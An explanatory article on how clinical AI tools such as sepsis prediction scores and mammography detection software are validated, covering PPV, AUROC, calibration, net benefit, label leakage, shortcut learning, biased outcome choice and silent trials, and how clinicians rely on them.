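# Risk scores and diagnostic AI in clinical practice: how they are validated and how clinicians use them

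## What the tools do and where the clinician comes in

Hospitals and clinics use AI tools to estimate which patients are likely to become ill and to find signs of existing disease. Both kinds of tool turn data that the health service already collects, such as blood results, vital signs or X-ray images, into a number or a mark on a picture. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who makes decisions about care) usually decides what to do next. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the final filter, and warns that people do not always review AI output consistently or well. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems. Whether patients benefit therefore depends on how often the output is right and on how clinicians respond to both correct and incorrect output.

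### A sepsis score and a marked mammogram

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body's response to infection goes out of control. Late treatment raises the risk of death. Patients on general wards are at a particular disadvantage because, as *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* points out, staff observe them less closely than patients in emergency departments or intensive care and record fewer vital signs and laboratory tests. A prediction score is meant to partly compensate for this lighter monitoring.

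One such score is the Epic Sepsis Model version 2, which hundreds of US hospitals run inside their electronic patient records. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Every 15 minutes, the model combines 66 features of the patient's record into a new score between 0 and 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis. Each health system picks its own threshold, and when a patient's score passes it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider starting treatment.

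The second family of tools works on images. Screening programmes take mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, of large numbers of women without symptoms. In the UK, two specialists check each mammogram, and under 1% of the women screened have cancer, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines detection software for such images in its guidance to manufacturers, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), as software that marks or highlights the parts of an image that may reveal an abnormality. The radiologist typically sees an outline around the suspicious area, often with a score for how suspicious it is, and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

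The sepsis score predicts an event that has not happened yet, while the outline on the mammogram marks a suspected cancer that either was or was not there when the radiographer took the picture. Detection is easier to check in principle, because a biopsy or a few years of follow-up can usually settle whether the mark was right. To check a prediction, researchers have to choose a time window and account for the possibility that treatment prevented the event. If a patient gets antibiotics after an alert and never develops sepsis, the alert looks false in the records even though it may have been useful.

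A radiologist can look at the area a tool has outlined on a scan and disagree with it, but a nurse who examines a patient with a high sepsis score may not find any signs of sepsis yet.

The type of data also doesn't determine which family a tool belongs to. *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores over Time* (2026), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, covers a model that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from the mammogram alone. Among women later diagnosed with cancer, the median score rose from 2.1 to 6.6 over the six years before diagnosis, while in the other women it stayed around 2. The lead researcher describes the signals behind these scores as invisible to the human eye, so a radiologist cannot check them by looking. Such scores are used for risk stratification, which means sorting patients by their estimated chance of a future event so that care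 can differ by group.

### Places in the care pathway

A care pathway is the sequence of steps, people and decisions that a service uses to manage a patient with a given problem. The same software can be used at several points in the pathway, and the clinician's job depends on where it is used.

An interrupting alert is the most intrusive arrangement. It opens over whatever the doctor or nurse is doing in the patient record, and they have to respond before carrying on. When the alert is for sepsis, the hospital expects them to assess the patient, judge whether infection is plausible, and either start treatment or dismiss the alert. Many hospitals then let staff mute further alerts for a while.

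A passive display shows staff the same information without interrupting them, for instance as a column in the ward's patient list. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies, two of which used the mammography equivalent, an overlay of heat maps and scores that radiologists could call up as they read. Neither study set a cut-off above which the radiologist had to act. With a passive display, clinicians are expected to look at the output and give it some weight, but they decide what to do.

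Worklist triage changes the order in which clinicians get to patients. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) describes an urban safety-net facility where Maggie Chung and colleagues computed a one-year cancer risk from each mammogram as it came in. The software flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms, and the clinic offered those women an immediate reading. Radiologists still read the other mammograms later, so an error in the score can delay a woman's reading but does not by itself prevent it.

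In screening, a "reader" is whoever interprets the image. Many European programmes use two, with further discussion or a third opinion when they disagree. Software can act as one of the two readers. In the most common arrangement that Sossavi and colleagues found, it replaces one radiologist, and another specialist arbitrates whenever the software and the remaining radiologist disagree. The software can read the image before or after the human does, and EDITH, a UK trial that plans to include nearly 700,000 women, is testing both orders. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes one group in which the AI looks for cancers after the human expert and another in which it looks first.

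The term "second reader" can mislead because it is used in two ways. In the European studies, it mostly means that the software has an independent vote, which can trigger arbitration even if the radiologist is sure of the answer. In the FDA guidance, it means that one clinician reads the image unaided, then immediately sees the software's marks and can reconsider. The guidance contrasts this with concurrent reading, where the marks are available throughout. Whether the marks appear after the unaided read or throughout, the clinician can overrule them.

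*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how people checked AI output in GEMINI, a study in one Scottish screening service. Two human readers first reached their usual decision without seeing it. If they did not recall a woman but the software flagged her, her case went to another human review, with the suspicious region now visible. This happened to 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers. When they overruled the software, the most common reason was that earlier mammograms showed no notable change. Of all the reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less.

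The software's position in the reading process seems to affect accuracy as well as workload. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated one commercial system in three positions on 249,402 stored mammograms. Replacing the second reader with the system reduced the share of cancers found by 1.58%, using it to sort low-risk and high-risk cases increased that share by 1.33%, and there was no evidence of a difference when it replaced the first reader. These differences are small, and a simulation cannot capture changes in how radiologists read when they know the software is in use.

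At the far end of the range, software is the sole reader and no clinician looks at the image. The closest cases in the Sossavi review are designs in which software clears the lowest-risk mammograms by itself, between 20% and 70% of examinations depending on the study. Some designs also recall the highest-risk women automatically. Clinicians read only the remaining mammograms, and can catch an error among the cleared ones only through later audit or when the woman returns with symptoms. Eleven of the 13 studies in the review were simulations on past screening data, so the evidence is mostly about what could work, rather than about services already running. NHS England promises that a specialist will still see every scan in EDITH.

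### Accuracy in 10,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs a tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 (2%) have the condition. The tool gives each patient a score and flags those above the alert threshold. Two of the main measures of its accuracy are sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. In this example, both are 90%.

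| | With the condition | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or, if the tool makes predictions, later develop it. Here it is 180 out of 1,160, or 15.5%. Staff deal with more than five false alerts for every true one, even though the tool is 90% accurate for both ill and healthy patients, because 10% of the large healthy group is more people than 90% of the small ill group.

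Real tools perform in this range. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the hospitalizations that Tuttle and colleagues studied. At the threshold they used, the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

PPV also rises with how common the condition is. If 20% of the 10,000 patients had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 1,800 true and 800 false alerts, a PPV of 69%. At 0.5%, roughly the rate of cancer in screening, the PPV would be 4%. A PPV measured in intensive care, where sepsis is more frequent, is therefore a poor guide to what share of alerts will be true on a general ward.

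Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. If a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 70% and raises specificity to 97%, the tool produces 140 true and 294 false alerts. The PPV doubles to 32%, but the tool misses 60 ill patients instead of 20. Vendors sometimes provide preset thresholds. The GEMINI software came with four, ranging from the most specific to the most sensitive.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate patients with the condition from those without it across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate, which is one minus specificity, as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, one could pair each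 of the 200 ill patients with each of the 9,800 others and count how often the ill patient has the higher score. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% at one threshold, the AUROC could be anywhere between 0.81 and 0.99. Even a high AUROC does not determine how many alerts a ward will get, because that depends on the threshold and on how common the condition is.

Two further measures assess whether the predicted risks are accurate and whether acting on them does more good than harm. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk will have the event. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, with the false positives weighted by the harm of acting needlessly. If staff would accept nine needless examinations to catch one case, each false alert counts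 for a ninth, and the net benefit in the example is 180 − 980/9, or about 71 per 10,000 patients. If they would accept only four, it is 180 − 980/4, or −65, and by this measure the ward would do better with no alerts.

### Relying on the tool too much and too little

Over-reliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong, and the tendency to do so is called automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two kinds of mistake that it causes with clinical software. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as giving antibiotics to one of the 980 healthy patients because of the alert. An error of omission is failing to act because no prompt came, such as overlooking one of the 20 ill patients because the tool raised no alert. Participants in the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of error.

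Omissions are harder to notice because there is no alert to look back at. Clinicians may also be more prone to them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* cites reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine classifies a case as normal. A related problem is automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully because it has been reliable so far.

Under-reliance means disregarding correct output, such as dismissing one of the 180 true alerts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, found reports of both over-reliance and under-reliance. Some studies also described clinicians' trust collapsing after they saw the AI make mistakes, even when it was performing about as well as they should have expected.

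Experience with the tool in the example can reasonably teach the same clinician to be too sceptical of alerts and too trusting when there is none. Most alerts they see are false, so they get used to dismissing them, and sooner or later dismiss a true one. Meanwhile, 99.8% of the patients without an alert are free of the condition, so the clinician comes to assume that any patient without an alert is safe, and overlooks one of the 20 who do have it.

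This is also why researchers learn little from how often clinicians agree with a tool. A doctor who dismissed exactly the 980 false alerts would override the tool 84% of the time and make no mistakes. Another doctor who dismissed the same share at random would dismiss about 152 of the 180 true alerts. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which outputs were correct. They rarely measure trust that way. Of the 57 studies in the Strong review that measured trust, six measured whether it was well placed.

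### Stages of testing

Testing usually starts with stored patient records, which researchers use to check whether the tool's output matches what is known about past patients. In a silent trial, they run the tool on live patient data but hide the output from the people giving care, to see whether it stays accurate despite the delays and gaps of a working hospital. A trial in care shows clinicians the output and compares their decisions, and preferably their patients' health, with those in care that does not use the tool. Monitoring after deployment checks for drift, a change in accuracy over time as patients, practice or data recording change. One study can cover more than one stage. GEMINI sent the software's extra flags to real reviewers but ran the software in the background to simulate the workload savings, so de Vries and colleagues could not fully assess how readers would behave if it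 took over part of their work.

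## Tests on stored patient records

Researchers can test a tool on stored records without risk to patients. They run it on the data recorded up to some point in each past patient's stay and compare the scores with what happened afterwards. These tests are inexpensive and can cover hundreds of thousands of people. The results depend heavily on which patients the researchers include, how they define the condition, and how much of each stay's data the model uses.

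### Internal and external validation

In internal validation, developers test a model on patients from the same dataset they used to build it. They usually set some of those patients aside at random before they start. Sepsis Watch, a neural network that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina has used since 2018 to detect sepsis, is a typical case. Valan, Prakash and colleagues report in *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* that the developers trained it on 80% of the data, used 10% for internal validation and kept the last 10% for testing.

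Testing a model on patients held back from training guards against overfitting, in which the model learns chance patterns in the training patients that do not recur in others. It does not show whether the model relies on the hospital's own habits. If doctors there order a lactate test for almost everyone with a fever, the patients held back will show the same pattern, and learning it will raise the model's score.

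External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. The easier version uses patients from the same hospital but a different period. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* describes such a test at Duke, where the developers trained the model on data from 2014 and 2015 and ran it on 39,786 encounters (visits or hospital stays) from 2018. The AUROC was 0.943, higher than the 0.882 in the internal test, so accuracy does not always fall in external validation.

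Applying a model in another country is a harder test. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a model on a public database of US intensive care patients and applied it unchanged to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of that drop may come from the labels rather than the model. The Berlin data had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred suspected infection from at least three days of antibiotics instead of the usual combination of antibiotics and a culture.

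### Calibration

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would change neither the order nor the AUROC, but a patient with a true risk of 20% would appear to have a risk of 10%. Such errors matter when a doctor tells a patient their predicted risk, or when a guideline recommends treatment above a certain risk.

Researchers check calibration in two steps. They first compare the average predicted risk with the share of patients who had the event. In the example of 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition, so the average predicted risk should be 2%. A model that averages 4% predicts 400 cases, twice as many as occur. This can easily happen when a hospital adopts a model built where the disease is more common.

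Researchers next check the calibration slope, which measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. They convert each predicted risk to odds (the risk divided by one minus the risk), take the logarithm, and fit a logistic regression of the actual outcomes on the result. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is zero, only 75% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event, while 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10% do. The ranking is still correct, so the AUROC does not reveal the problem. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together.

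A hospital with enough data of its own can correct both errors by re-estimating the intercept and slope. This changes the predicted risks but not the order in which the model ranks patients, so it cannot fix poor ranking.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts true and false positives on one scale. For a tool that flags some of n patients, the formula is:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, and p is the risk at which a clinician would act. The weight p/(1 − p) is the harm of a needless treatment relative to the benefit of a helpful one. A clinician who is exactly undecided about treating a patient with a 10% risk must think that a 10% chance of helping balances a 90% chance of treating needlessly, so one needless treatment is a ninth as bad as one helpful treatment is good.

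For the example tool, with its 180 true and 980 false positives, the formula gives +0.0071 per patient at p = 10% and −0.0065 at p = 20%, matching the earlier results of 71 and −65 per 10,000 patients. The break-even point is where p/(1 − p) equals 180/980, so p = 180/1,160, or 15.5%, which is the tool's PPV. For any tool, acting on its alerts is better than doing nothing only if the PPV is higher than the risk at which one would act.

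Doing nothing isn't the only alternative, because staff could also examine everyone.

| Risk at which one would act | Act on alerts | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0179 | 0.0190 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0170 | 0.0101 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0071 | −0.0889 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.0065 | −0.2250 | 0 |

If the action is so harmless that staff would take it at a risk of 0.1%, they do better to examine everybody without using the tool. Following the alerts is the best of the three options when p is between about 0.23%, the share of unflagged patients who have the condition, and 15.5%. A decision curve plots these net benefits across a range of values of p.

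Poor calibration can reduce net benefit even when a model ranks patients well. If a model predicts twice the true risk for every patient, a hospital that wants to act at a risk of 10% and sets its alert threshold there will act on patients whose true risk is 5%.

### The first Epic sepsis model at Michigan

Epic Systems, whose electronic record software many US hospitals use, built its first sepsis model on data from three health organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, which had not supplied any of that data. The test used the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.63,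 and calibration was poor too.

With an alert threshold of 6 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. It detected 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. The PPV was 12%, so these alerts have a positive net benefit only for a hospital that would act on a sepsis risk below 12%.

Wong and colleagues also found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts. This figure is more useful than the sensitivity, because an alert about a patient who is already on antibiotics adds little.

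Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to two choices Epic made. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments assign in different ways, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare (the US public insurer for older people) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded scores produced after clinicians had intervened. Some of the difference between 0.63 and 0.83 therefore arises because the Michigan test was harder, and not only because the model performed worse at a new hospital.

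### Predicting what clinicians already suspect

The timing matters because the first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. Suppose a doctor examines a feverish patient, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. Two hours later the patient's blood pressure drops and the record meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In the training data, orders like these often come shortly before sepsis, so the model learns to raise the score after one is placed. A test on stored records counts the raised score as a correct prediction two hours ahead of sepsis. On the ward, the alert would go to a doctor who already suspected sepsis and had just ordered antibiotics.

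Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer (the label) leaks into the data the model uses to predict it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this affected the first Epic model in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan. They took the highest score in each hospitalization as the model's prediction and varied the cutoff time after which scores no longer counted. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis.

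| Scores that counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks strong in the top row and useless in the bottom row, although both rows cover the same patients. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the data behind the score reflects clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024).

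Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Any model also has fewer test results to work with early in a stay. To estimate how much that mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's drop may therefore have come from having less data and a harder task.

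Using the highest score may also have contributed. Do and colleagues point out that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores by chance, because there are more scores to choose from. Patients with sepsis at Michigan met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, whereas those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. That difference could help explain an AUROC below 0.5, which on its face means that the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

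Leakage can also enter through the definition of the disease. The sepsis definition that researchers used for Sepsis Watch requires a blood culture order. If clinicians don't suspect sepsis and don't order a culture, a patient who has sepsis counts as healthy. If the model flags that patient, the test records a false alarm, even though a hospital would want the model to find such patients.

### Different hospitals and different definitions

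Tuttle and colleagues note that the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across published external validations of the first Epic model. The lowest figure comes from Kamran's strictest test, but the patients also differed between studies.

In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom summarises a comparison of nine US hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and mid-2022. The Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients, and that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. The share of alerts that are correct (the PPV) usually rises when a condition is more common, so a hospital with many sepsis cases can have a higher PPV despite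 a lower AUROC.

The mix of patients can change the AUROC just as much inside one health system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's second model, which each health system trains on its own patients, in 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters and 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and few of those patients had sepsis. Such patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill, so a dataset with many of them gives a high AUROC even when the model is little help with difficult cases.

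In that study, Dutta and colleagues mainly set out to test the same scores against three common definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, which most clinical researchers prefer and on which the model was trained; SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for surveillance.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
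|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model's AUROC was highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, and its share of true alerts was highest under Sepsis-3. Calibration was relatively poor under all three definitions, and the model had a positive net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms are given little weight. Because the choice of definition affects the scores, comparing sepsis models from separate publications requires first checking which definition each one used.

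Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, pooled external validations of several of Epic's models. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, they found 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65 for sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.76 for the end-of-life index and 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The averages were consistently lower than the figures Epic had published, and three fell below the company's confidence intervals.

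Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that an independent evaluation at four health systems had since validated its current sepsis model. Its point about the age of the evidence is fair. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which seems to be the evaluation Epic meant, reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but also a low PPV and large differences between institutions. The first model's pooled average of 0.65 is a poor guide to how it would perform at a particular hospital, because individual results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

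Sepsis Watch is the main example of a sepsis model that performed well outside the place it was developed. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The earlier preprint covered 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. AUROCs ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 without retraining on local data.

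Even here, the AUROC was a poor guide to how the tool would work at each site. Valan and colleagues set the threshold separately in each department so that 20% of alerts would be true (a PPV of 20%). Sensitivity was then between 61% and 76% in three departments, but only 27% in the fourth, which had the highest AUROC. The departments differed less when sensitivity was fixed at 60% instead, with a PPV of 16% in the fourth and 20% to 24% in the others. Accepting a PPV of 16% instead of 20% would therefore more than double the fourth department's sensitivity, but a manager who looked only at the AUROC would not see this trade-off.

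The Ohio results also do not show how much the model adds to clinicians' judgement. Its inputs include medications, its definition of sepsis requires a blood culture order, and the researchers counted all scores up to the time of sepsis, including any that followed a treatment order. An AUROC of 0.9 calculated this way does not indicate how Sepsis Watch would perform in the strictest of Kamran's tests.

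Stored records are very useful for comparing tools, because researchers can run all of them on the same patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, compared six scores for clinical deterioration in 362,926 encounters at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The AUROC was 0.895 for eCART, a machine-learning model, and 0.808 for the Epic Deterioration Index. NEWS, a points score that a nurse can add up by hand, reached 0.829, higher than the Epic index. At matched sensitivity, the PPV was 17.3% for eCART and 6.3% for the Epic index. Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, so independent researchers should check its lead, but the two had no such stake in the result for NEWS. A hospital can't know whether an AI score is an improvement unless it also tests the simple score it already has.

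### Reference standards and shortcuts in images

To test a diagnostic tool, researchers must determine which patients had the disease at the time of the scan. The method they use is called the reference standard, such as biopsy and follow-up for breast cancer. For pneumonia on a chest X-ray, the best available standard is often the opinion of one or more radiologists. If the tool is more accurate than those radiologists, a test against their opinion cannot show it.

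Follow-up matters because women get a biopsy only if someone suspects cancer. Suppose the software marks a small cancer that both radiologists overlooked. The mark counts as a false positive if the researchers rely on the original decision, but as a true positive if they follow the woman until the cancer is diagnosed two years later. However, a cancer found two years later may not have been visible on the earlier image.

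The choice of images can also make a tool look better than it is. Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers often assemble a test set in which it is common to avoid collecting an enormous number of scans. This may leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged, but it raises the PPV. If half the images show cancer, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 90%, compared with 4% at the 0.5% rate used earlier for screening. Researchers can also inflate sensitivity and specificity if they pick clear-cut cancers and perfectly healthy breasts and leave out the benign lumps, scars and poor-quality images that cause most of the difficulty in a clinic.

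Image models can also reach the right answer by using a feature that just happens to accompany the disease in the training set. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About a third of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% of the NIH images. The model's AUROC was 0.931 on held-back images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

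The reason seems to be that the model could identify where an image came from. When the researchers trained a network to identify the source, it was right more than 99.9% of the time. Using the source alone, and predicting pneumonia for every Mount Sinai image and no pneumonia for every NIH image, would have given an AUROC of 0.861. To test this explanation, the researchers varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When both sources had the same rate, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on images from the training sources. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one source, the model did better on images from the training sources but not on the Indiana images.

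An internal test cannot reveal a shortcut like this, because the held-back images contain the same clue. An external test will also fail to reveal it if the new hospital shares the quirk, such as a portable X-ray machine that staff use only for the sickest patients. Researchers therefore also look at which parts of the image influence the output, or remove the suspected clue and test again.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

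All these tests rest on the assumption that the outcome in the records is the one that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) showed what can happen when it isn't, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They studied a commercial risk score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more appointments and dedicated nurses. The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year.

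Cost can be used as a substitute for illness because sick people tend to cost more and insurers record every payment. However, Black patients in the data cost less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the model gave them lower scores. The health system automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above a threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients put forward automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

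A standard check of accuracy by subgroup would have missed the problem. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the model was well calibrated for cost in both groups. The error was the choice of cost as the outcome, which a subgroup check using the same outcome could not detect. Obermeyer and colleagues found it only because they could also compare the scores with measures of health, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and the number of chronic conditions.

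The same problem could affect sepsis models. Valan and colleagues found that Sepsis Watch performed similarly for Black and White patients in Ohio. But if doctors were slower to order blood cultures for one group, some of that group's sepsis would not be recorded as sepsis, and the model would look equally accurate for both. To rule this out, researchers would need an outcome that depends less on doctors' decisions, such as death or sepsis identified by expert review of a random sample of charts.

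### The missing response

Stored records show what clinicians did without a tool's output, so researchers have to guess how they would have responded to it. When researchers calculate net benefit, for example, they assume that staff act on every alert. At Michigan, where 88% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis, staff might well have dismissed many of the true alerts along with the false ones. They might also have given unnecessary antibiotics to some of the 6,128 patients flagged in error.

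Simulations of mammography software have the same gap. If the software flags a woman whom both original radiologists had cleared, no arbitrator looked at her images, so the researchers have to assume what an arbitrator would have decided. The estimated number of cancers found depends on that assumption.

The tool being tested can also affect the patient records. Kamran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the scores they evaluated could have triggered alerts while the patients were in hospital. If an alert helped to prevent sepsis, it would look like a false alarm in the records. They thought this was unlikely to change their results, because an earlier Michigan analysis that excluded patients eligible for alerts had found a similar AUROC.

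The 183 Michigan patients who received antibiotics late are the clearest group that the first Epic model might have helped. Some of their doctors may have considered sepsis and decided to wait for test results, while others may not have considered it. The stored records do not show whether an alert would have changed treatment in either case.

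## Accuracy tests on live hospital data

A patient's record is complete by the time researchers use it to test a tool, but parts of it were missing while the patient was in hospital. A laboratory result may carry the time a nurse drew the blood but reach the record an hour later. A nurse on a busy shift may enter the 2 pm vital signs at 4 pm. If a test on stored records uses the earlier times, the model gets data it would not have had on the ward. Tests on live data avoid this error and also show how many alerts a ward would get, and when.

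### How a silent trial works

In a silent trial, also called a shadow trial or shadow mode, a hospital connects the finished tool to its live systems but hides the scores from clinicians. Researchers save each score with the time it appeared, then compare it with what later happened to the patient. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes the output as neither entering the medical record nor influencing decisions. The tool therefore cannot change the outcomes that researchers use to judge it.

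*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model tested at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset. A research team then ran it silently on clinic patients from August to December 2020, and its AUROC on their 523 kidneys was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

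The team considered several possible causes. The new patients were younger, more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different even after the usual processing. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs before feeding them to the model raised the AUROC to 0.85. That figure came from the same patients the team had used to find the fault, so they retrained the model on all the data and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. In that trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.91, a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 54%.

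More testing on the original images would not have exposed the fault. Other problems that appear only in live use are less dramatic. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of tools for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends using a silent phase to measure how late data arrives, how much is missing, and how often patients are of a type the model cannot handle.

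### What silent trials usually leave unmeasured

Most published silent trials are narrower than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC and PPV. Far fewer checked the output against what clinicians could establish about the patient at the time, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. This is a missed opportunity, because researchers in a live trial can ask a specialist to assess a patient who is still in the hospital instead of relying on codes and orders in the record.

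The reviewers also found less discussion of how people would use the tool and whether anyone had consulted them. Kwong and colleagues did some of this work by timing the software, which took under a minute to produce a result, and giving families a questionnaire about the use of AI in their care.

The reviewers found no formal guidelines for silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, describe the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. Their collaboration, Project CANAIRI, is developing guidance on silent trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. A silent trial cannot measure how clinicians respond to alerts, because the alerts are not shown to them.

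### The second Epic model at four health systems

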